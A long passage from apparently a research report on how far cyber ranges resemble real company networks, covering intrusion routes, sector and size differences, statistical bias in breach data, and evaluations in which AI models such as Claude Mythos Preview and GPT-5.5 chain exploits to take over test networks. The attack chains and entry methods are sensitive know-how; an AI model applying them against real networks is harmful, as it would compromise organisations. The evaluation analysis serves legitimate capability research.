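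Intruders can also get past a second factor. In one case Sophos handled, employees opened a document that seemed to come from a trusted colleague, typed their passwords into a fake page and approved the sign-in prompt that followed. The attacker captured the tokens that proved the employees had signed in. Nearly a week later, the attacker sent a new round of emails from a real employee's account, and victims saw no prompt because their earlier approvals were still valid. Microsoft's default lifetime for such a token is 90 days. The attack reached more than a fifth of the staff before Sophos stopped it. The failure was partly neglect, because the company had left long sessions in place and put off resetting passwords.

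A password leak is sometimes an early sign of a ransomware attack. Help Net Security, citing Verizon's data, reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had a leak in the 95 days before the attack. A company that noticed the leak would have had some time to change the password, but many companies never learn of their leaks.

Other intruders get in without exploiting a missing patch or setting. A group that Mandiant calls UNC3944 telephoned help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for new passwords and second factors. By changing the second factor, the help desk removed the protection that would have stopped an attacker with a stolen password. Verizon separates this from phishing because the attacker talks to the victim live and can answer objections, so advice about checking an email's sender doesn't help. Companies can require help desks to call employees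 back before a reset, but an automatic scan wouldn't detect that this rule was missing.

Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers whom companies had hired under false or stolen identities. Voice phishing, insiders and break-ins through another company together account for 22% of the intrusions where Mandiant identified how the attacker got in, and few of them would show up in a patch report or a directory audit.

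Verizon's figure of 48% for breaches involving a third party is much less useful for this purpose. It includes breaches through a flaw in a supplier's product, even when the supplier had released a patch that the victim hadn't installed.

### Starting inside the network

A cyber range that starts the attacker with a foothold skips all the entry routes in the table. Mandiant's "prior compromise", in which one group gets in and another takes over its access, is the closest real counterpart. It accounted for 10% of known entries in 2025, but in ransomware cases it was the most common route at 30%, twice its 2024 share.

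According to Kutscher, the median time between one group breaking in and a second group receiving access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools straight away. A range that gives the attacker a working connection at the start imitates this arrangement fairly well.

Starting on an ordinary user's laptop also fairly imitates what follows some other kinds of entry, since a stolen or phished password often leaves the intruder in the same position as Tarn's clerk. An intruder who exploits a software flaw usually arrives on a server or firewall instead. That machine may hold valuable data or other people's credentials, but it may also sit behind another firewall, cut off from the staff's laptops. A model's score on a test that starts from a user's laptop is therefore weaker evidence about the 32% of intrusions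 that begin with a software flaw.

Some intruders don't need the internal network to steal data. In 2025 a group exploited the Oracle flaw, stole documents from the business application and later sent extortion emails to the victims. Another group, which Mandiant calls UNC6040, phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a malicious copy of an online business program, which gave it their companies' data. Gaining access was most of the work in both campaigns, and a cyber range that measures progress towards domain administrator does not reproduce attacks like these.

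For attacks that do continue inside, the two parts multiply:

*chance of a takeover = chance of getting in × chance of a takeover from inside*

A cyber range that starts a model inside the network measures only how often it can take over a network once it has a foothold. If a model succeeds at that 30% of the time but can get into only 5% of companies, it would take over 1.5% of the companies it tried, or 15 out of 1,000. If it bought access instead, it would take over 30% of the companies where access was for sale.

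Criminals already use AI for the part of an attack that such ranges leave out. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic examined 793 malicious users whom Anthropic caught on its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of their requests for help with entry techniques, 44% concerned phishing and 32% software flaws, but nobody knows how many led to a break-in. Phishing's share of the breaches Verizon studies has barely changed in recent years, which suggests that better-written emails haven't yet made much difference to companies.

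Some ways of getting in are easier to reproduce in a cyber range than others. *AgentCyberRange* already gives the attacker web addresses to attack. Deceiving employees by phone is harder to reproduce because a range has no employees, and if software played the part of a clerk, its designer would decide how often it was deceived.

Starting the attack inside the network also removes the defenders' first chance to stop it. Staff at the water utility CISA tested stopped intruders three times before they got in.

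## Differences between sectors and between large and small organisations

CISA tested the water utility and the government organisation with nearly the same methods, but they responded so differently that no single description of "the real enterprise network" would have fitted both.

Organisations in larger samples differ just as much. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 26% of organisations still had flaws from 2021 that let an intruder gain privileges, and 11% had such flaws from 2018. Real networks vary from well maintained to badly neglected, and a cyber range represents one level of maintenance.

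### What makes some networks weaker than others

The researcher Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation can't afford effective security. *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011) describes a firm whose one IT employee is so busy fixing faults and installing new systems that she has no time to maintain the old ones. Such firms put everything on existing hardware until it breaks, and whoever they can persuade to look after it adds back doors to make the work easier. Nather found that $2,000 bought mostly older, less effective products, including a scanner that lists problems the firm can't afford to fix, and didn't cover monitoring.

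In a later talk, summarised by Jisc, which provides IT services to British universities, Nather added expertise and influence to money as explanations. An engineer may know that a server is dangerous and have the budget to replace it, but lack the influence to make the sales director accept a day without it. Nather (2025) also says in *Falling Off the Edge, and How to Help* that one year's budget cuts or a single breach can push an organisation below the line.

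Regulation helps some organisations more than others. A hospital or bank has to satisfy inspectors, which helps its security staff argue for funding. But Nather observed that poorer organisations do the minimum that will satisfy the auditor, and an auditor may ask for a written policy without checking whether anybody reads the logs.

Equipment that lasts for decades makes security harder even for rich companies. In the British government's cyber security survey, a large manufacturer said its machines rely on old software that would not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard.

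A company's history also affects its network. Semperis interviewed a global shipping company that is spending several years reorganising about 30 Active Directory forests. A forest is a group of domains that share a common design and trust one another, and many companies need only one. The shipping company didn't say how it ended up with so many, but mergers are a common cause.

### Differences between sectors

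Verizon's industry chapters give the share of breaches that began in each of three ways. The last column gives the average score, out of 100, that users in each sector reported to Semperis from their first Purple Knight audit of Active Directory.

| Sector | Software flaw | Phishing | Credential abuse | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 42% | 9% | 14% | 51 |
| Government | 40% | 20% | 8% | 46 |
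| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% | 61 |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% | 57 |
| Finance | 22% | 20% | 15% | 60 |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% | 66 |

Government looks weaker than finance on both measures. Its directories scored 14 points lower, and its breaches began with a software flaw nearly twice as often. Sean Deuby, a chief technologist at Semperis, attributes the low score to a lack of money, which would also explain slow patching.

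But the attackers also differ. Spying was a motive in 33% of the government breaches whose motive Verizon knew and in 3% of those in finance. If spies exploit software flaws more often than criminals do, such flaws would account for a larger share of breaches in government than in finance even if both patched equally well. Verizon also warns that its government data come from few contributors and that public bodies must report more kinds of incident than private firms. About 31% of government breaches were staff errors, mostly letters and emails sent to the wrong person, which are not evidence about the state of the network.

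In education, some of the 34% came from the Oracle flaw that a gang exploited in 2025 before a patch existed. The gang had more than 100 victims, many of them in this sector.

The audit scores have a weaker basis because Semperis's chart divides fewer than 100 respondents among nine sectors, an average of about eleven per sector at most. Retail and government have the lowest scores in the table and also had the highest shares of breaches through software flaws. This would be expected if neglect affects both directories and patching, but six sectors are too few to show it.

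The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that about 60% of finance and insurance firms had sought outside advice on cyber security in the past year, compared with 26% of transport and storage firms. Only 50 finance firms answered the question, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Seeking advice shows interest in security, but it doesn't show that a firm followed the advice.

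### Hospitals and their equipment

Healthcare has the best scores in the table but a lot of old equipment. Claroty (2023), which sells security products for such equipment, found that 14% of connected medical devices ran an unsupported operating system. Imaging devices, such as X-ray and MRI machines, made up 32% of these. Hospitals told Claroty that they often had to pay for security updates on top of an already expensive support contract. Manufacturers said an update might break functions that the American medical regulator had certified.

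Fortune (2020) reported a much higher figure from an earlier study by Palo Alto Networks, in which 83% of internet-connected imaging devices were vulnerable, up from 56% in 2018. Palo Alto Networks attributed the rise to the end of Microsoft's support for Windows 7. The two studies are compatible if imaging devices are a small part of all connected medical devices. Claroty's figures imply that unsupported imaging devices were about 4.5% of the total, so if 83% of imaging devices were unsupported, imaging devices would make up only about 5.4% of the total.

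Claroty's 2025 study covered over 2.25 million medical devices at 351 healthcare organisations. 24x7 (2025) reports that 89% of the organisations had at least one device from the riskiest 1%. These devices had insecure internet connections and flaws that ransomware gangs were exploiting. The 89% mostly reflects the organisations' size. They had about 6,400 devices on average, and if the risky devices were spread at random, an organisation with only 220 would have an 89% chance of having at least one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine in Ten Healthcare Organizations Use the Most Vulnerable IoT Devices* (2025) reports that the risky devices are connected to 20% of hospital information systems, so an intruder could use them to get further in.

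Healthcare has the lowest share of breaches through software flaws in Verizon's data, despite its many outdated machines. A directory audit doesn't examine scanners, and most scanners sit inside the hospital, where an outsider can't reach them. An intruder who has phished a nurse could reach them afterwards, but Verizon's figures cover only how intruders first got in.

### Differences by size

The sources classify firm size differently. Tarn, with 600 employees, is small in Verizon's report, where the threshold for a large firm is 1,000, but large in the DSIT survey, where it is 250. Semperis uses five size groups, and Tarn falls in the second-smallest.

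DSIT's survey is the best evidence on differences by organisation size because it chose firms at random to represent British businesses of all sizes, rather than relying on firms that had bought a product or suffered a breach. It covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

| Control | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
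| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Any requirement for a second factor | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| List of critical equipment and data | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Monitoring tools or monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |

The first column mainly describes firms with fewer than ten employees, because most businesses are that small. The person most responsible for cyber security had an IT job in only 3% of these firms. In firms with 10 to 49 employees, that person was most often an office manager.

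One person at each firm answered the questions, and nobody checked the answers. Having a 14-day policy is also easier than following it, as the repair records from Qualys's customers showed. Only 155 large firms took part, so the 70% figure could be about seven points too high or too low by chance, but the differences between large firms and the rest are much bigger than that.

Nevertheless, 69% of large firms had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest firms. Most of these incidents were phishing, and firms with more employees receive more phishing emails. Large firms are also more likely to have the tools to notice an attack, so their higher rate isn't evidence that their networks are weaker.

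Large firms may be more likely than small ones to be ransomware victims, even though firms with fewer than 1,000 employees made up about 96% of the victims whose size Verizon knew, because nearly all firms are that small. If 999 of every 1,000 firms had fewer than 1,000 employees, a large firm would be about 40 times as likely as a small one to be a victim. Verizon doesn't know the victim's size in about two thirds of all its breaches, which could change the result in either direction.

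Mid-sized organisations had the lowest Purple Knight scores. Organisations with more than 10,000 employees averaged 73 and those with up to 500 averaged 68, but the three groups in between averaged 52 to 56. Deuby explains that the largest can pay for specialists and the smallest have simple directories, while the IT staff of a mid-sized company do everything and leave Active Directory alone until something fails. An administrator at a manufacturer with about 600 employees told Semperis that his directory was a "historical building" that he had to clean up step by step. Deuby's explanation is convincing, but the scores add little support because about 70% of respondents worked at organisations with 2,000 or fewer employees, so the three largest groups had about 30 respondents between them at most.

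### Better controls and more weaknesses

A large firm can take better care of each machine and still have far more weaknesses in total:

*total weaknesses = hosts × weakness density*

Suppose a small firm has 50 machines and one usable weakness for every ten, while a large firm has 20,000 machines and one for every hundred. The large firm has a tenth as many weaknesses per machine, but it has 200 in total, compared with five at the small firm.

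Yes/no survey answers don't show gaps in coverage at large firms. A firm that requires a second factor for 99% of its 10,000 accounts would reasonably answer "yes" to DSIT's question, and would still have 100 accounts that need only a password. A five-person firm that answers "yes" probably has none. Large firms also have more old systems that can't use a second factor, and more teams that can ask for an exception.

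A large firm's extra weaknesses don't necessarily make a takeover easier. They may not connect to one another, and a large firm is more likely to have somebody who notices an intruder trying them.

### A small firm in the cloud

An accountancy practice with twelve employees rents all its software. Its email, files and accounts program run on a large provider's servers, and its laptops install updates automatically. It has no server, no Active Directory and no dedicated security staff.

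The practice's staffing and budget put it below Nather's security poverty line. It may still have a lower density of weaknesses than a manufacturer fifty times its size, because it has no service account from 2012 or unsupported test bench. Nather described moving everything to a provider with a clean new network and managed security as a way out of security poverty, but she noted that untangling old systems can double the price of the move. A practice that started in the cloud avoids that extra cost, but Tarn, which moved only its email, would have to pay it.

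The practice might also do badly in DSIT's survey. If the owner says the firm has no policy on updates, it counts as lacking that control, even though the provider patches the servers and the laptops update automatically.

The firm's remaining weaknesses are in its user accounts. If the owner's password is enough to sign in, an intruder who phishes it can read every client's tax records without having to reach another machine. Only 43% of British firms with fewer than ten employees require two-factor authentication for anything.

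The practice also depends on how well its suppliers secure their own accounts. Verizon found that only 23% of the supplier organisations it examined had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the findings on weak passwords and bad permissions took almost eight months. If the company that manages the practice's laptops has these weaknesses, an intruder could reach all of that company's clients through one administrator's account.

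A range built around Active Directory doesn't represent this practice. A model might fail every step in the range and still write a phishing email good enough to get the owner's password.

### A large bank and its new subsidiary

A bank with 60,000 machines has a security team that monitors the network 24 hours a day. The bank has just bought a lender with 300 employees and 500 machines, whose only IT engineer left during the sale. To let staff share customer files, the bank has configured its directory to trust the lender's accounts.

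Suppose the bank has 300 usable weaknesses, or 0.005 per machine, and the lender has 100, or 0.2 per machine. The merged company has about 0.0066 per machine, which still looks excellent. But an intruder who phishes one of the lender's employees lands in a network with 40 times as many weaknesses per machine as the bank's, probably outside the view of the bank's security team.

The trust lets the lender's accounts use whatever the bank's administrators have opened to them, but it doesn't by itself give the intruder control of the bank. The accounts might reach only one folder of customer files or, through a careless group membership, a server where a domain administrator signs in. A bank administrator who repairs a lender's machine could also leave credentials on it, as Tarn's IT manager did.

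Nather's security poverty line is hard to apply to the lender if it only concerns money, because the lender's parent bank has plenty. The bank's security team could afford to replace the lender's old loan program, but the managers who bought the lender may not let the team interrupt its business in the first year. The team's lack of influence therefore explains the lender's condition better than a lack of money. A survey or audit that recorded the bank as one organisation would miss the part most attractive to an attacker.

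### The firm that a small, undefended range resembles

A small range like those AISI uses has its own directory and servers. The attacker starts inside the network, and nobody responds to alarms. The accountancy practice has no such network, and the bank has one but monitors it.

The closest match to a cyber range is a firm with between fifty and several hundred employees that still runs its own Active Directory and has no security staff. A number of such firms probably exist, since 20% of Britain's medium-sized businesses and 9% of its large ones didn't report any monitoring in the survey. The true share of undefended firms is probably higher, because the survey counts a company as monitored even if nobody reads the alerts from its monitoring tool. However, 70% of medium-sized firms have an outside security provider, and some of these providers respond to attacks at night and at weekends.

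Tarn resembles a cyber range in most respects, including its unread logs, but its network is larger and much older. The lender is closer to a range in size. It would be a more valuable target than the range suggests, because there is a bank behind it, and most practice labs stop at a single domain.

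## Sampling and reporting bias in security statistics

Most statistics on company networks come from penetration tests, vulnerability scans and investigations of intrusions, so they leave out companies that have had none of these. Those are the companies that a small, undefended cyber range most resembles. If the companies covered differ consistently from the rest, the figures have selection bias, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

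### Who buys a penetration test

A firm that buys a security test because it takes security seriously probably has a more secure network than average, but one that buys a test because of a recent break-in or a big customer's demand may have a less secure one.

Suppose 20% of firms buy tests, and testers become domain administrators at 60% of them. Suppose also that testers would succeed at 85% of the firms that don't buy tests. The rate for all firms is an average weighted by the size of each group:

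*true rate = buyers' share × buyers' rate + others' share × others' rate*

If 20% of organizations buy penetration tests, and testers succeed at 60% of the buyers but would succeed at 85% of the others, the true rate is 20% × 60% + 80% × 85% = 80%. The published 60% then understates it by 20 percentage points. If testers instead succeed at 85% of the buyers and would succeed at 60% of the others, the true rate is 65%, and the published 85% overstates it by 20 points.

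Test results alone can't show which assumption is right, because testers learn nothing about firms that don't hire them. If 20% of firms buy tests and the published rate is 60%, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% (if testers would fail at every other firm) to 92% (if they would always succeed). A large sample can make the figure look more trustworthy than it is, since ten thousand tests would give the 60% a margin of error of about one point even if the true rate were 80%.

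For small and medium-sized firms, penetration-test statistics seem more likely to understate weaknesses than to overstate them. A firm below Nather's security poverty line can't afford a test and probably wouldn't have time to fix what the testers found. Repeat customers also lead to understatement. The sample that TechTarget advertised had more than 250 tests at just over 150 organisations, so some clients were probably tested more than once and had a chance to close the attack paths found earlier. For large firms, it is harder to guess whether the statistics overstate or understate weaknesses, because regulators and customers push both careful and careless firms to buy tests.

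### Who calls in investigators

Breach reports cover firms that attackers have already broken into. In an appendix to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach appears in the data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, a record of it reaches a contributor, and that record meets Verizon's quality rules. He warns that ransomware's 48% share of breaches doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

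These conditions favour attacks that are easy to notice, because ransomware gangs tell their victims what they have done and spies try to stay hidden. Verizon acknowledges that it may overrepresent ransomware because so many samples are available. Its contributors include Coveware and DigitalMint, which help ransomware victims deal with their attackers. If an intruder copied Tarn's files and left, nobody would read the logs or call an investigator. Breach reports therefore probably understate quiet intrusions, including those in which the intruder used only real accounts.

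Breach reports also make common weaknesses look more dangerous than they may be. Suppose investigators find a flaw in 80% of breached networks, and the same flaw is present in 75% of networks that nobody has breached. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

*odds ratio = odds of the flaw in breached networks ÷ odds of the flaw in unbreached networks*

If a flaw is present in 80% of breached networks and 75% of unbreached ones, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, in the first group and 75 to 25, or 3, in the second. The odds ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, where 1 would mean no connection. Finding the flaw in 80% of breaches is therefore little evidence that it caused them. A flaw present in 4% of breached networks and 1% of unbreached ones would probably get less publicity, but it is a much better warning sign, with an odds ratio of about 4.1.

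The choice of comparison group alone makes a fourfold difference to the odds ratio. Sophos found that second factors were missing or incomplete in 59% of its cases. In DSIT's survey, 53% of British businesses reported no requirement for a second factor, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.3. But most of those businesses are tiny. Among medium-sized businesses, which are closer to Sophos's typical client, only 21% reported no requirement, which gives a ratio of about 5.4. Neither ratio is reliable, because Sophos counted incomplete set-ups and DSIT didn't.

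### Careful firms with more breaches

Comparing breached and unbreached firms can still mislead if attackers prefer one kind of firm. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, show that simple correlations can link higher security spending or more updates with more compromises. An invented example with 2,000 firms shows how this happens:

| Firms compromised | Patch quickly | Patch slowly |
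|---|---|---|
| Large | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Small | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| All | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

Firms that patch quickly have a third less risk in both size groups, but almost twice the risk in the bottom row. This is because most of them are large, and attackers in this example succeed ten times as often against large firms. A vendor could use the bottom row to argue that patching doesn't work.

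Woods and Böhme conclude that once researchers account for how much threat firms face and how exposed they are, the quality of their security becomes important in explaining which firms are compromised. They do not recommend any single indicator of that quality, and found the clearest results in studies that used several.

### Whose machines run a vendor's sensor

Companies such as Qualys and Datadog collect their figures through sensors, which are programs or scanners that report the condition of a machine. Their figures include a machine only if its owner is a customer and has covered it with a sensor. Both conditions make networks look better than they are. Customers have a security budget and somebody who cares about the results. The machines they forget to cover are often the worst kept, and an old system like Tarn's test bench may not be able to run the vendor's program.

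Free auditing tools may have the opposite bias, since some people run them because they already suspect trouble. The size of this effect depends on how common a weakness is:

*odds in the sample = true odds × (chance that a weak network takes part ÷ chance that a sound one does)*

Selection bias is much less likely to overturn a finding that applies to nearly everyone than one in the middle of the scale. Netwrix found passwords that never expire in 98.9% of the domains it counted. Even if these domains were ten times as likely to take part as others, about 90% of all domains would have the problem. Picus cracked at least one password hash in 46% of the environments it tested. If these environments were ten times as likely to take part as others, the true share would be only about 8%.

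Large customers can also outweigh small ones in pooled data. Suppose a vendor has one customer with 100,000 machines, 1% of them unpatched, and nine with 1,000 machines each, 20% of them unpatched. Across all machines the unpatched share is 2.6%, but the average customer has 18%. Verizon tries to correct for this by weighting scan data so that every organisation counts equally, which describes a typical company better but a typical machine less well.

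### What enters the record

Verizon does not claim that its findings represent all breaches. Its methodology appendix describes the data as "a sample of convenience", meaning the cases Verizon could get. Verizon acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the data and classified ones less likely. Organisations that must disclose breaches by law will therefore be overrepresented.

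Verizon normally counts an incident only if it has at least seven recorded details, spread over 34 possible fields. It exempts confirmed data breaches and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Other incidents are more likely to be counted if the victim kept good logs or paid for a thorough investigation, so those on neglected networks are more likely to be left out.

Verizon also leaves unknown values out of its percentages. This is reasonable if the missing cases resemble the others, but nobody can check whether they do. The victim's size is known for only 7,619 of the 22,625 breaches, and 94% of those victims were small. The share of small victims across all the breaches would be 32% if every victim of unknown size were large, and 98% if every one were small.

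Verizon's margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 points, measures only the chance variation in a sample the size of Verizon's. It doesn't account for breaches that nobody noticed or reported. The appendix also describes the problem of confirmation bias. Verizon searches its whole dataset for patterns, so it has no separate data to test them on.

### What testers choose to write down

Many penetration testers leave most minor problems out of their reports, because a list of 300 could distract readers from the three that matter. Counts of weaknesses based on these reports are therefore likely to be too low, especially at badly neglected companies, where testers may reach their goal early and stop.

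Published accounts of single tests, such as CISA's red-team reports, have the opposite bias, because failed tests are less likely to appear in print.

Verizon's figures for how common an attack technique is depend heavily on the type of record. Stealing credentials from a Windows machine appeared in 34% of threat intelligence reports, which are analysts' write-ups of attackers' methods, but in only 20% of incidents. Exploiting a software flaw to gain privileges appeared in 20% of the write-ups and 9% of the incidents. Analysts probably choose to write about more skilled attackers, and they have more time to list every technique. A defender who relied on the write-ups would expect about twice as many of these attacks as the incident records contain.

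### What sellers choose to headline

Vendors have a reason to emphasise the problem that their product solves, and the bias is usually towards alarm. Their headlines often overstate the findings of the studies behind them, as when Picus presented a share of environments as a share of passwords.

Verizon sells security services, and its publicity makes stronger claims about AI than its report does. Its press release of 19 May, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), claimed that "AI is fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", while admitting that the data predated the latest models. The report concludes that attackers mostly use AI to speed up techniques that defenders already know. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted techniques it examined were rare.

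The release also announced that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, but according to the report, Verizon has tracked how breaches begin for only "a few years". Software flaws do lead as the first step of a breach, but credential abuse still leads when all steps are counted.

### How a definition changes a number

The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon says the share would have been 16% if it had not added pretexting, its term for live deception, to its list of ways a breach can begin. The new category therefore accounts for a third of the fall.

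Suppose an intruder phones Tarn's help desk, pretends to be an engineer, obtains a new password and signs in with it. Under the old list, the first step Verizon could record was the use of the password, but under the new one it is the phone call. The attack and the weakness that allowed it are the same, but the breach no longer counts towards credential abuse.

Some of the remaining six points may also come from changes in data collection rather than in attackers' habits. Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk, including on the single-flaw campaigns mentioned earlier. In a sample of 1,000 breaches, of which 220 began with credentials and 200 with software flaws, adding 160 breaches from such campaigns would raise the share of software flaws from 20% to 31%, the figure Verizon reported. The share of credentials would fall from 22% to 19%, although intruders used just as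 many stolen passwords as before. Verizon doesn't publish how many breaches came from bulk collection, so readers can't tell how much of the change it caused.

### The case against security surveys

Surveys of financial losses have drawn the harshest scholarly criticism. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) concluded that such surveys deserve "no faith whatever". The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. The averages should match, and a few men who exaggerate wildly account for most of the difference.

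Losses from cybercrime have the same lopsided distribution. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million, each answer represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft, officials discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

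Florêncio and Herley also show how differences in willingness to answer can distort a survey. If half of all victims reply but only a tenth of other people do, the sample contains five times its proper share of victims. False answers matter most when the experience being surveyed is rare. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% invent one, half of the reported cases are false.

Only some of these problems affect figures on weak networks. One false answer among 1,000 firms can't move a yes-or-no percentage by more than a tenth of a point, and reading a directory's settings with a program avoids exaggeration by respondents. But uneven response rates affect audits as much as surveys, and a few extreme cases can dominate totals and averages, such as the mean number of weaknesses per host. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to disregard estimates that give an average without the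 median or some other measure of how concentrated the results are.

### Better data and their limits

Published raw data let others recount cases under their own definitions, for example by moving pretexting back into credential abuse. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* has an appendix on estimating risk from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of incidents recorded in Verizon's format. Anyone can check the database, but it relies on incidents that became public, so it misses the same quiet intrusions.

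Insurers, unlike investigators, have a known denominator. An insurer with 10,000 policies and 200 claims knows that 2% of its clients claimed. If it kept all their application forms, it can compare the security of firms that claimed with that of firms that didn't. Its figures still exclude firms it refused to insure, losses too small to claim for, and firms like Tarn that may not know they have lost anything.

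In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed studies of which security measures work because no authority collects and ranks them. Managing the systems that outsiders can reach ranked first, and regular patching ranked second. Both researchers have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer. Insurers can observe exposed systems and missing patches from outside a client's network, so these measures may rank highly partly because they are easier to study than directory permissions.

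Government assessments avoid commercial bias, since CISA has no product to promote, but they are still subject to selection bias. A government could also collect data that firms won't give to competitors. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* that companies have regarded information about their defences, incidents and losses as too sensitive to share. They propose cryptographic methods that calculate totals for a group of firms without revealing any one firm's answers. These methods would keep answers private but couldn't correct answers given carelessly.

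Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when their biases differ. Verizon's contributors include CISA, Censys, Qualys, Shadowserver, Shodan, Sophos, SpecterOps and Tenable, so Verizon's figures may match one of theirs because both draw on the same records. Mandiant isn't on the list, so its 32% for software flaws is a more independent check on Verizon's 31%, though both may have counted victims of the same campaigns.

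The finding that intruders seldom need a software flaw once they are inside is better supported. Testers avoid exploits that could crash a client's server, so their results alone might understate the importance of flaws. Criminals have less reason to be careful, but they also seldom exploited flaws to gain privileges in the incidents that Verizon examined. Both groups mostly use credentials, settings and permissions instead.

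### What each kind of evidence can support

One documented intrusion is enough to prove that an attack path existed in that network, and selection bias doesn't weaken that proof. For judging how weak ordinary company networks are, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can support | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Random surveys of firms, such as DSIT's | Differences in reported controls between kinds of firm | Firms describe themselves too kindly |
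| Large audits and scans by sensors | Which weaknesses are nearly universal, and which machines owners repair last | Misses firms that aren't customers and machines nobody covered |
| Insurance claims compared with policies | Which differences between insured firms go with losses | Misses uninsured firms and unnoticed intrusions |
| Penetration tests with published rules | What attack paths consist of, and how far a tester gets in a given time | Could be too high or too low |
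| Breach investigations | How the intrusions that somebody noticed unfolded | Favours loud attacks and says nothing about unbreached networks |
| Sellers' surveys and headlines | Which problems deserve a better study | Usually too alarming |

Technical tests of a random sample of firms would provide better evidence than any of these sources. DSIT surveyed a random sample of firms without testing their systems, while CISA tested real networks that were not randomly selected.

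## How many weaknesses cyber ranges contain, beside one measured production network

Lin and colleagues tested professionals and AI agents on a live university network and published a list of everything both groups reported. Some builders of cyber ranges publish the number of hosts in their ranges and the weaknesses they planted. These figures allow a rough comparison of weakness density, the number of usable weaknesses per host.

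### AISI's ranges

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance of the simulated network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its first ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The number of planted weaknesses is probably lower than 32, because some steps, such as exploring the network or signing in to another machine with a password the attacker already has, don't need a new one. AISI's report on Mythos Preview counts steps rather than hosts, so readers can't calculate the number of weaknesses per host from it.

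The scores also depend on how long a model may work. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks, including this range, and concluded that a low score may reflect a small token budget rather than a lack of ability. The later result of 6 in 10 had a different cause, a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site, and the earlier version had got stuck in the site's office network.

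After the first Mythos Preview result, AISI announced that it would build ranges with the defences these ones lack, including hardened systems, monitoring, and staff or software that respond to an intrusion.

AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks, and SpecterOps also sells such ranges to other evaluators. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* describes them as "significantly larger" than other platforms for testing AI but gives no number of hosts. The scenarios reproduce attack paths that the company's testers have used against real clients, which SpecterOps calls its "greatest hits". This makes the paths realistic, but it leaves out the clients against whom the testers made no progress.

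### Eight ranges with harmless hosts

Six security experts built the eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange*, which have a total of 156 internal hosts. Of these, 43 are on an attack path, and an attacker has to rule out the other 113, which are harmless. In the sparsest range, 3 of 18 hosts are on the path, and in the densest, a third are.

If each of the 43 hosts has at least one usable weakness, there are at least 43 ÷ 156, or about 0.28, weaknesses per host. The real figure is higher because many hosts have several. In one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting program and gained full control of its server through a database on the same machine. The database contained a password for a website's control panel. The model uploaded its own program to the website's server, then gained full control of that server through a misconfigured permission and a reused sign-in key. It then broke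 into a third machine through a software flaw from 2024.

That makes at least seven weaknesses on three hosts. If the other 40 hosts on attack paths had weaknesses at the same rate, the eight ranges would contain about 100, or 0.64 for each host in the ranges.

GPT-5.5 performed best of the six AI systems tested. Starting with only the address of an entry point, it completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. The average rose to 46.3% when the prompt described the weaknesses. Each attempt was limited to 500 steps and two hours, and higher limits might have raised both figures.

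Some of the agents' failures could also happen to an intruder at Tarn. The agents spent many steps on hosts that had nothing to exploit. In one range they broke into the company's wiki but didn't search it for the credentials to the next system, much as an intruder at Tarn might overlook the script from 2014.

Some of the ranges also have defences, including antivirus software, honeypots and an AI model that reacts to noisy scans. Agents could often rewrite a program that antivirus software had deleted and get back in, but they repeatedly set off the honeypots. The ranges do not test attacks on Windows domains or cloud permissions, so they leave out the weaknesses that CISA's red teams used most.

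### Ranges in which every host is weak

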